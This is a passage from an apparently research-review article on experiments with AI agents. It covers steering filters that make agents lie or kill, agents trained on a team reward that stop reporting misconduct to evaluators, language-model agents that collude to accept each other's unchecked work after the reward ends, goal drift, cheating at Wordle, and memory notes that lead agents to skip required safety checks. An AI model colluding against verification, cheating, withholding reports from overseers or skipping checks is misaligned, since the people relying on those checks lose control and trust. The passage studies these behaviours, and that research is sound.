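| α | Agent that lies 90% of the time, steered toward honesty | Agent that lies 20% of the time, steered toward lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 90% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 76% |
| 1 (filter only) | 10% | 90% |

### What the filter costs

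Mujtaba and colleagues compared the filter with an "artificial conscience", which lowers an agent's estimates for harmful actions during training. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and harm is scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Killing | Deception | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
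| Same agent, filter at α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 79 | 100 |
| Same agent, filter at α = 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 65 | 95 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 102 | 98 | 106 |

The harm here is mostly exploitation, since the agents learned it while pursuing points. At α = 0.5, the filter reduced total violations slightly more than the conscience did, but it lowered the agent's score by 14 points, compared with 2 for the conscience. At α = 1, the agent's own estimates have no effect on its choices, and it scores no higher than an agent choosing at random.

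Much of the reduction in violations at low settings did not depend on whether the filter discouraged or encouraged harm. The extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) includes both kinds. At α = 0.2, average violations fell from 162 to 106 with filters that discouraged harm, and to 108 with filters that encouraged it. Points fell to about 19 in both cases. A likely reason is that the agent played more randomly, which lowers both violations and points.

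Comparing opposite filters at the same setting removes this problem. At α = 0.8, the deception score was 71 with a filter against deception and 159 with a filter for it. For killing, the scores were 74 and 144. The filter therefore controls the harm it targets. Total violations differed much less, at 96 and 110, because each filter targeted a single attribute.

The classifiers also produced many false positives. The one for killing detected 94% of the choices that involved killing, but based on its reported scores, only about one in nine of the choices it flagged involved killing.

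### Reversing alignment from training

Mujtaba and colleagues then took the agents trained with a conscience and steered them toward harm. The table shows the results at α = 0.8.

| Harm | Trained for points | Trained with a conscience | Conscience, then steered toward this harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 163 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 162 |
| Physical harm | 180 | 113 | 149 |
| Stealing | 134 | 105 | 137 |
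| Trespassing | 197 | 102 | 116 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 121 | 108 |

For killing, deception and stealing, the steered agents were at least as harmful as agents that had never had a conscience. Unfairness fell instead of rising, probably because its classifier was the weakest, with an accuracy of 67%.

Mujtaba and colleagues describe this as reversing alignment from training, which is true of the agents' behavior, but it is poor evidence that the agents had kept an underlying harmful disposition. At α = 0.8, the filter supplies most of the preference for harm, and it would supply the same preference to an agent that had never learned to play. Killing in these games also takes no more skill than defecting in a matrix game, because the agent only has to pick an option from a list. Steering a random agent with the same filter would show how much of the harm came from the filter alone.

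The steered agents harmed others and also earned less for themselves, with their points falling from 27.7 to an average of 14.6. Judged by the game's payoffs, this resembles spite, but some of the loss probably came from the same randomness that lowered points when the filter discouraged harm.

### Harm that returns without relearning

When α is set to 0, the formula becomes π(a) = P<sub>agent</sub>(a), which is the original policy. The agent at the gate, which lies 26% of the time at α = 0.8, goes back to lying 90% of the time at its next choice, because the filter never changed its weights. The agent may be in a different place in the story, since the filter influenced its earlier choices, but in any given situation it will choose as it did before the filter was applied.

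Unlike a filter, the conscience changes the agent's learned estimates, and those changes would remain if a developer switched the conscience off and stopped the agent's training. An agent with a filter and an agent with a conscience may therefore behave equally well in a test, but only the filtered agent can revert in a single step.

Because the weights stay fixed, an attacking skill that appears after the model loses a filter or changes role can't be newly learned, as it might be after continued training. If a one-sentence role instruction is enough to bring out the skill, anyone who can write the prompt can use it, without the access to the weights that retraining would require.

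An experimenter could test whether defensive training weakens attacking skill by taking a model from the end of self-play, training it further only as a defender, and giving it the attacker's instruction at intervals without updating its weights. Its attacks on a fixed outside model would show how much usable skill remained. If the model began refusing to attack, the experimenter could no longer tell whether it had lost the skill or was unwilling to use it, and would have to measure how long it took to relearn attacking instead.

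## Agents trained on a shared team reward, tested without enforcement and against outsiders

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gave one network up to nine roles with a single shared reward, unlike Self-RedTeam, which gave its two roles opposite rewards. The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and comes from the AI company General Reasoning. It plays a "CEO" that can hire up to eight specialists, each another copy of the same model, for tasks such as writing software, doing research or trading. The organization's score is the sum of its members' rewards. As in GRPO, training reinforces attempts that score above the average for the same task. It reinforces everything every member wrote in those attempts, even if one of them contributed nothing.

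A teammate's points therefore count as much as an agent's own (w = 1). The reward has no term for anyone outside the organization, so their weight is zero. Over 200 training steps, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

Zarov and colleagues tested ten saved versions of the model, from steps 50 to 200, on games it had not trained on. Only the versions from steps 50 and 100 came before step 150, so a change that first shows up at step 150 could have happened at any time after step 100. Zarov and colleagues report no results for these games from before reinforcement learning began.

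### Contributions with and without punishment

Zarov and colleagues ran the public goods game with and without a further stage where players could punish one another. The table shows the average share of their endowment that players put into the common pot.

| Training step | No punishment | With a punishment stage | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 94–97% | 45–48 |
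| 100 | 81% | 94–97% | 13–16 |
| 150 | 31% | 94–97% | 63–66 |
| 200 | 51% | 94–97% | 43–46 |

Without punishment, contributions stayed between 31% and 47% from step 150 to step 180, then recovered to between 50% and 53%. With punishment, they showed no trend.

Every version of the model began the game generously, but later versions often stopped contributing by the final round. From step 150 on, nobody contributed in that round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. A selfish player has the least reason to contribute in the final round because doing so can't encourage anyone to contribute later. Players who keep their tokens while sharing in the pot are exploiting the others, which requires no skill.

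The punishment may have worked mainly as a threat, since contributions near 95% leave little to punish. Similarly, the planner in the matrix games kept the learners cooperative even when it was fining them almost nothing.

The model's weights were the same with and without the punishment stage, so the comparison removes enforcement from the situation but not from training. It shows how much the disposition to contribute depends on the possibility of punishment, but not how a group would behave if it played with punishment for a while and then lost it. Zhao and colleagues' grid experiment suggests that such a history can matter.

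### A more cautious stag hunt

The stag hunt has eight players and three rounds. The agents' reasoning suggests that a player who chooses hare always gets 4 tokens, and that the stag hunt succeeds only if at least six players join. During training, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

If each player had independently chosen stag with a probability of 56%, at least six would have done so in about 24% of rounds. The actual success rate was 49%, so many players must have chosen stag in some rounds and few in others. One failed hunt probably led to more. In a game at step 180, for example, only four players chose stag in the first round. An agent that had taken hare then chose hare again, because it would have needed five others to choose stag too.

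Taking hare is closer to caution than to exploitation, because an agent that does so gains nothing from the others' failure. The agents' stated reasons also suggest caution, as the share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to between 96% and 100% from step 150 on. The share that used explicitly self-interested language did not increase. It was 30% at step 50 and 18% to 25% at the end, a difference that was not statistically significant.

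These reasons explain less than they seem to. Most agents already mentioned safety at step 50, and nearly all of them chose stag anyway. The later agents also wrote about 1,100 words of reasoning each, up from 700, so they had more room to mention any consideration.

Baumann and colleagues' learners kept hunting stag after the planner was removed because they were still learning from the game's payoffs. Avalon-M1-Mini never trained on this game, so the game's payoffs could not have sustained the behavior.

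### Tokens spent against the other team

The intergroup game comes closest to measuring spite. Eight agents play in two teams, and each agent divides its tokens among four uses. The figures for an agent's own team are what remains after subtracting the other three uses.

| Use of tokens | Step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Against the other team | 56% | About 2% at steps 150–165, 10–12% at steps 180–200 |
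| Kept by the agent | 20% | 47–58% |
| For the agent's own team | About 24% | Roughly 30–50% |
| For all eight agents | At most 1% | At most 1% |

Zarov and colleagues call the spending against the other team spite. Whether it fits the definition used here depends on what the spender gets back, and the paper gives neither the payoffs nor the prompts for this game. The same allocation could mean quite different things under different rules. In these invented examples, a token is worth 1 point to an agent that keeps it:

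| What a token spent against the other team does | What the spender's side gets | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys 3 of the rivals' points | Loses 1 point | Spite |
| Moves 3 points from the rivals to the spender's team | Gains 2 points overall | Exploitation |
| Destroys 3 of the rivals' points, and the team that finishes ahead wins a prize | Loses 1 point but has a better chance of the prize | Rivalry for gain |

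Under the first rule, an agent that cared only about its own team would never attack. An agent that attacked would be giving the rivals' points a weight below −1/3. Under the other two rules, an agent with no ill will toward the rivals might attack because doing so earned points. Attacks could also benefit its team later if they left the rivals less able to attack in return.

The change in spending is indirect evidence that attacks didn't increase the attackers' reward. As the model got better at earning rewards in training, it nearly stopped attacking and spent the tokens on itself and its team. If attacks earned nothing, the step-50 agents may have been spiteful, or they may just have been playing badly. But the later agents also hunted stag less often, and a successful hunt presumably earns more than hare, so we can't assume they had learned to pick the option with the higher reward. Without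 the payoffs, we can say only that the early agents were hostile to the other team, for unknown reasons.

Attacks declined, but the agents showed no more concern for outsiders. The pool that benefited all eight agents never got more than 1% of the tokens. *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups* (Van Lange and Bergmann, 2026) argues that mistrust of outsiders leads people to favor their own group, and that relations can worsen into hostility when each group's gain is the other's loss and people feel threatened. By that account, the later agents showed favoritism without much hostility. Whether the early agents were responding to a real conflict of interest depends on the missing payoffs.

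The agents also did not simply apply their training reward to the new game. They kept half their tokens, and agents that valued their teammates' points as much as their own would have little reason to do that unless a token given to the team was worth no more in total than one kept.

The agents were still training on the same team reward when the rate later rose from about 2% to between 10% and 12%, so the rise doesn't show a harmful behavior coming back after a reward was withdrawn. That reward had never penalized hostility between teams, and both the fall and the partial return were side effects of training on other tasks. Contributions without punishment also moved back toward their step-50 level late in training, so the model may have changed in some general way that had little to do with outsiders. Zarov and colleagues added new training tasks during the run, which may have caused the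 change. They trained the model only once, so another run might not show the same rise.

### Harming outsiders and protecting them

Zarov and colleagues also put the agents in scenarios where they could harm or protect people outside the group. In one, a company wanted its engineers to sign a doctored safety report, and at least 99% refused at every stage of training. In a second, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack, and none attacked the simulated target.

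However, the agents became less likely to warn anyone. In the cyberattack scenario, an agent reported the plan to the evaluations team in 77% of runs at step 50, but in at most 3% from step 150 on. In a scenario where agents could take control away from a human committee, none did, but they raised concerns with an inspector or the committee less often, falling from 100% of runs to at most 7%. The share of engineers who told the regulator about the doctored safety report fell from 68% to about 37%, rose back to 68% at step 190, and ended at 53%.

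Except for that recovery, this resembles the later intergroup games, where agents rarely attacked the other team and gave almost nothing to the pool they shared with it. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this.

### Did cooperation become more conditional?

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made the model's cooperation more conditional, rather than making it more selfish or collective-minded. In their reading, cooperation lasted where it was enforced or brought a benefit within the episode, and declined where it relied on trust or brought no such benefit.

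The public goods results support this only for part of the training. The gap in contributions between games with and without punishment widened sharply from step 100 to step 150, but at step 200 it was about the same as at step 50, so contributions did not become more dependent on enforcement over the whole period.

The stag hunt fits the half of this interpretation about trust. But a successful hunt is also rewarded within the episode, so cooperation should have lasted if the other half is right.

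The results of a game about self-sacrifice fit this reading less well. A crew of eight is running out of breathable gas, and two members must leave, and die, for the other six to survive. The crew can draw lots but can't force anyone to go. The share of agents who left when chosen by lot rose from 61% at step 50 to 77% at step 170, and was 68% at step 200. This reading predicts a decline, because leaving brings the agent no payoff. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. The crew ran out of gas in 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, too few to establish a decline.

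In a fishing game, agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every stage, and the stock never collapsed. This supports the reading only weakly, because the game gave agents the quota and they may have just followed it. They could also report others to an authority but never did.

The results better fit the narrower claim that doubts about what others would do discouraged the later agents more easily. These agents contributed generously at the start of the public goods game and then gave up, and they abandoned stag hunts that they thought would fail. In the two fatal runs at step 200, agents chosen by lot waited for the group to decide, and nobody acted.

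Their training may not have prepared them for such doubts. An agent in the organization never had to rely on a partner whose plans or interests it couldn't check, because it could read everything its teammates wrote, including their reasoning, and no teammate had a separate reward.

### Whether the team reward was responsible

The team reward may not have caused the changes. Zarov and colleagues did not train a single-agent comparison model on the same tasks, which they list as a limitation. *s$^3$* (2026), which describes another method for training teams of language models, makes the same criticism. It adds that Avalon-M1-Mini started from a model fine-tuned on another model's output, and that no test separates the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

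Another part of the training might also explain the caution in the stag hunt. For long trading tasks, Zarov and colleagues used an objective based on the logarithm of wealth to make agents avoid risk. Under a purely logarithmic objective, an even chance of doubling or halving one's money has no value, although it gains 25% on average. Their version tolerates somewhat more risk than a purely logarithmic one. A model that had practiced avoiding ruin in trading might also prefer a certain 4 tokens to an uncertain stag.

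Longer reasoning may also have contributed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning language models became free-riders in public goods games where players could choose an institution with punishments and rewards. If reasoning itself makes models contribute less, any training that lengthens it could have the same effect, whether the training rewards a team or a single agent.

To test the effect of removing the team reward, an experimenter could take the model at step 150, when agents used only about 2% of their tokens against the other team, and continue training it with each agent rewarded only for its own results. A second copy would need to train on the team reward for the same number of steps. Hostility rose to 12% in the original run with the team reward still in place, so without the second copy, an experimenter who saw the same rise would probably blame the removal of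 the reward.

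## Colluding agents after their reward stops or their partner is replaced

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let language-model agents interact under a reward that favored misconduct, then removed the reward partway through and recorded what they did next. The experiment tests whether misconduct outlasts its incentive, not what happens when a designer removes a prosocial reward. The models' weights never changed, so any behavior that persisted must have come from the text in their context, which included a full record of their earlier dealings.

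### A rule that the agents cannot follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang built an environment to study how collusion begins. In it, two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes. In each episode, both agents test a Python function and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange evidence and accept or reject each other's work. The rules require each agent to base its verdict on its partner's complete log of tool calls. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

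The reward favors accepting. An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly and another 10 if its partner judges the agent's work correctly. When both have done their work properly, they earn 20 points each if both accept and nothing if both reject. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both accept.

Any loss from the collusion falls on whoever relies on the checks, not on the agents themselves, so it is exploitation at most. Accepting takes no skill, so the experiment tests only the agents' disposition to break the rule.

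### Many continuations of the same history

Cahyono let each pair play with the reward until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the pair's history. Fifteen histories came from each of three models (GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Cahyono resumed each of the 45 histories many times, changing one factor each time. With the control pairs and some smaller tests, this came to 1,325 runs. All continuations of a history start from the same saved text, so differences between them can't come from how the pair began to collude.

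The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
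| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the reward stopped silently, the agents no longer saw scores, but their instructions still described the reward, so they had little reason to change. The notice is a better test because it told agents in every episode that rewards had ended and that the verification rule still applied. Accepting then earned nothing, but most of the colluders still broke the rule, while agents without a rewarded past always followed it in the same situation.

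GPT-6-Luna colluded less after the notice, but the drop appeared in only 8 of its 15 histories and could be chance. Deleting the instruction to maximize reward made no further difference (59%). One Gemini agent wavered, wrote that "strict adherence led to failure, while a pragmatic approach was rewarded", and then accepted.

This result depends on the task. Cahyono repeated the experiment with five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases instead of testing code. They colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop but in only 1 of 25 after the notice. Cahyono saved only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily.

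### A penalty that left collusion profitable

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, but it was too small to remove the incentive to collude. If both agents have done their work correctly, mutual acceptance still earns each of them 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 points, while mutual rejection earns 0. The penalty would have to exceed 20 points for mutual rejection to earn more. The result is therefore weak evidence that these agents ignore penalties.

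The audit message came with the same 10-point penalty and told the agent that its acceptance had broken the rule. Collusion fell in all 15 GPT-6-Luna histories, so the explanation affected this model far more than the penalty did. The other two models mostly kept colluding.

### Were the agents only repeating themselves?

Language models tend to continue patterns in their context. A model whose history ends with several acceptances might accept again regardless of its situation, and Cahyono would then have measured only repetition.

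The inertia control tests this explanation. Cahyono cut each history off before the first mutual acceptance, leaving mostly rejections, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough evidence. Agents that merely repeated themselves would have kept rejecting. Instead, GPT-6-Luna accepted in 29 of 30 first verdicts, DeepSeek in all 30 and Gemini in 29 of 30, about the same as fresh agents.

Blind repetition therefore can't explain the results, but a weaker tendency to follow precedent still might, because a new rule that permits accepting is a stronger reason to change behavior than a notice that payments have ended. The control is also less informative for DeepSeek, whose shortened histories averaged about two rejections, compared with more than eight for Gemini.

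### Replacing one of the colluders

Cahyono also replaced one agent with a new one under the same name by wiping its memory, while the partner kept the full history.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped: remaining colluder accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stopped: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward on: collusion re-forms within five episodes | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
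| Reward on, both agents fresh: collusion forms within five episodes | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, a colluder whose partner had been replaced still accepted most of the work it saw that lacked the required log. An operator who counted only mutual acceptances would miss this and conclude that the replacement had solved the problem. The newcomer's rejections seem to have had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluders accepted less of this work than the 88% and 100% they had accepted with their old partners. Telling GPT-6-Luna about the replacement had no effect, and none of its verdicts mentioned the new partner.

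With the reward on, collusion came back. In GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, it developed faster when one agent was a remaining colluder than when both were new. New DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that a remaining colluder could hardly have sped it up.

Collusion came back faster mainly because one of the two agents was already accepting, not necessarily because the colluder taught the newcomer anything. In GPT-6-Luna, the colluder accepted 75% of the time and the newcomer 40%. If their choices were independent, both would accept in 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of episodes, close to the 33% that Cahyono observed. Two fresh agents each accepted 31% of the time, so both would accept in about 10% of episodes if they chose independently, and they did so in 12%. Gemini was the only model in which newcomers clearly accepted more often beside a colluder (49%) than fresh agents did together (22%).

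Even when the newcomer came from a different model, collusion re-formed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new.

### Pricing agents that collude with only one partner

Q-learning agents that set prices behave very differently when their partner changes. In a much-studied simulation, two of these agents act as rival firms and learn to charge more than competing firms would, at their customers' expense. Each agent chooses its price after observing what both charged in the previous period.

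Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents, froze their policies and then matched agents from different pairs. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when the two agents' original pairs had settled on the same price.

This happens because a new partner's prices lead an agent into a part of its table that is largely untrained. The table covers all 225 combinations of the two previous prices, but as exploration fades during training, a pair visits only a few of them.

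In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found the same collapse in a similar simulation with 20 possible prices. Agents that could keep learning colluded again, but only after many more rounds. When agents could observe only their own previous price, any collusion they had learned survived a change of partner, because their policies could not depend on a rival's prices.

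Cahyono suggests a similar explanation for the language models: a colluder has learned to treat a summary as good enough evidence, no matter who sent it.

The comparison is inexact because the pricing studies paired two trained colluders, whereas Cahyono paired a colluder with a fresh agent. An experimenter could make the tests comparable by pairing colluders from two different histories. If each accepted as often as it did with a fresh agent, and independently of the other, they would collude in about 53% of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 98% for DeepSeek and 31% for Gemini, even without a reward.

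Cahyono also tried the replacement test in a simulated market, but the market had no honest baseline to return to because fresh GPT-6-Luna agents started with prices above the monopoly level. Replacing a colluder with a fresh agent therefore ended the collusion by raising prices.

Whether language models collude also depends on their partner. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model sellers settled into collusion after 195 rounds on average, but it found no lasting collusion when a language model faced a trained Q-learning agent. The language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learner did not respond. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) found that keeping the same partner raised the profits of Q-learning agents. It also affected prompted Qwen models when they couldn't see their rival's price,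 but two other model families showed no such effect.

### What the agents needed to remember

Wiping both memories ended collusion in every history. Cahyono then deleted one part of the memory at a time after a silent stop:

| Part deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |

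No single part accounted for the behavior in all three models. In DeepSeek, any two of the three parts were enough to sustain it. In Gemini, the effect of deleting the messages depended on how the collusion had begun. Pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work still colluded in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for pairs that had drifted into collusion. The reasons the agents gave for their verdicts may have preserved the agreement.

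A small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that whether agents keep colluding depends mostly on whether they remember being rewarded for it. After the reward silently stopped, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding at once, even though one of those episodes was a rewarded mutual acceptance. Agents that remembered five episodes colluded 24% of the time at first, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Agents with the full history kept colluding at a steady rate of 72% for all ten episodes.

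Colluding without a reward was therefore not enough to keep the behavior going. The agents may have needed to remember both the early episodes, when rejecting earned nothing, and the later ones, when accepting earned a reward. This is a guess, but it fits the Gemini agent's reasoning.

The disposition was also narrow. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna colluders whether the complete log had arrived, they always answered truthfully, although their partner lost 10 points if they said "no". They rarely accepted work that their partner had admitted might be wrong (2 of 27 episodes). GPT-4o, by contrast, misbehaved broadly after training on insecure code.

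### Repairing the channel

Cahyono removed the cause of the collusion by telling the agents that complete logs now fit through the channel. Bob's work was then deliberately faulty for three episodes. Alice accepted it in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none with DeepSeek and 2 with Gemini. Agents without a memory accepted it at almost the same rate, so the colluders had not become careless about bad work in general.

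The repair worked immediately, without anyone first having to catch an agent breaking the rule. But it removed the need to break the rule, since an agent with the complete log can accept good work legitimately. Cahyono did not bring back the character limit, so we don't know whether the colluders were still willing to rely on summaries.

### Agents whose goals change partway through

Other experiments change an agent's instructions instead of its reward. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The models pursued a temporary goal, such as profit, before returning to their main goal, such as reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the models strayed from the main goal afterwards, either by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell stocks they already held.

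In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which had to minimize emissions and then maximize profit. This is loosely like removing a prosocial objective, although the agents were told from the start that the emissions goal was temporary. Most models switched to profit with little delay. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the new goal but pursued it less consistently.

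In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profit to emissions reduction after 15 steps, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. As in Cahyono's experiment, only some models followed their record over their current instructions.

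Investments complicate these results because an agent that does nothing after the switch still holds its old stocks. A colluder has to accept again in every episode, so Cahyono's measure is clearer evidence that a disposition is still active.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studies repeated cheating while the incentive stays in place. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. The paper reports that they often needed several games to discover this, but that a model that had cheated once was almost certain to cheat again. The record of earlier games showed the model how to find the answer, so it preserved the skill of cheating as well as the disposition to cheat.

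### A disposition stored outside the weights

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* gives a compact way to describe an agent with a memory. In its notation, the agent's output is

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)]),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the current task and M(x) for the stored experience that the agent has in front of it. After Cahyono replaced one agent and stopped the reward, the colluder and the newcomer had the same θ and the same kind of task. One accepted between 56% and 99% of the time, depending on the model, and the other never did. The difference was in M.

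Retraining changes θ but not M. A developer could train a model to follow the rule and then load the old history back into its context, including all the evidence that breaking the rule had been rewarded. The new training might teach the model to disregard that evidence, but nobody has tested this on Cahyono's colluders. In the experiments on role changes, a one-sentence instruction could bring out a behavior that the weights supported. A long history can do the same without any instruction to misbehave.

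The history can also come from another agent. In tests by Menon and colleagues, several models kept to their goal when they worked alone but drifted from it when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted.

Deleting a model's conversation history is much more reliable than telling the model to disregard it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user repeatedly insist on a wrong answer and then withdraw the claim. Retractions and instructions to ignore the earlier pressure restored normal answers in only two or three of 14 combinations of models and question sets, while removing the conversation restored them in all 14.

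Cahyono's agents kept full transcripts, but many working agents write themselves short notes instead. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that such notes can carry a disposition into new tasks more strongly than transcripts do. In the experiments, users told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old file. A fresh session of the same model then received high-stakes tasks that required a check first. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%. Full transcripts usually had a smaller effect.

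In the notes, a request about one chore had often become a standing rule, such as never to ask before acting. A reader could not have reliably picked out the dangerous notes, because how broadly a note was worded did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely.
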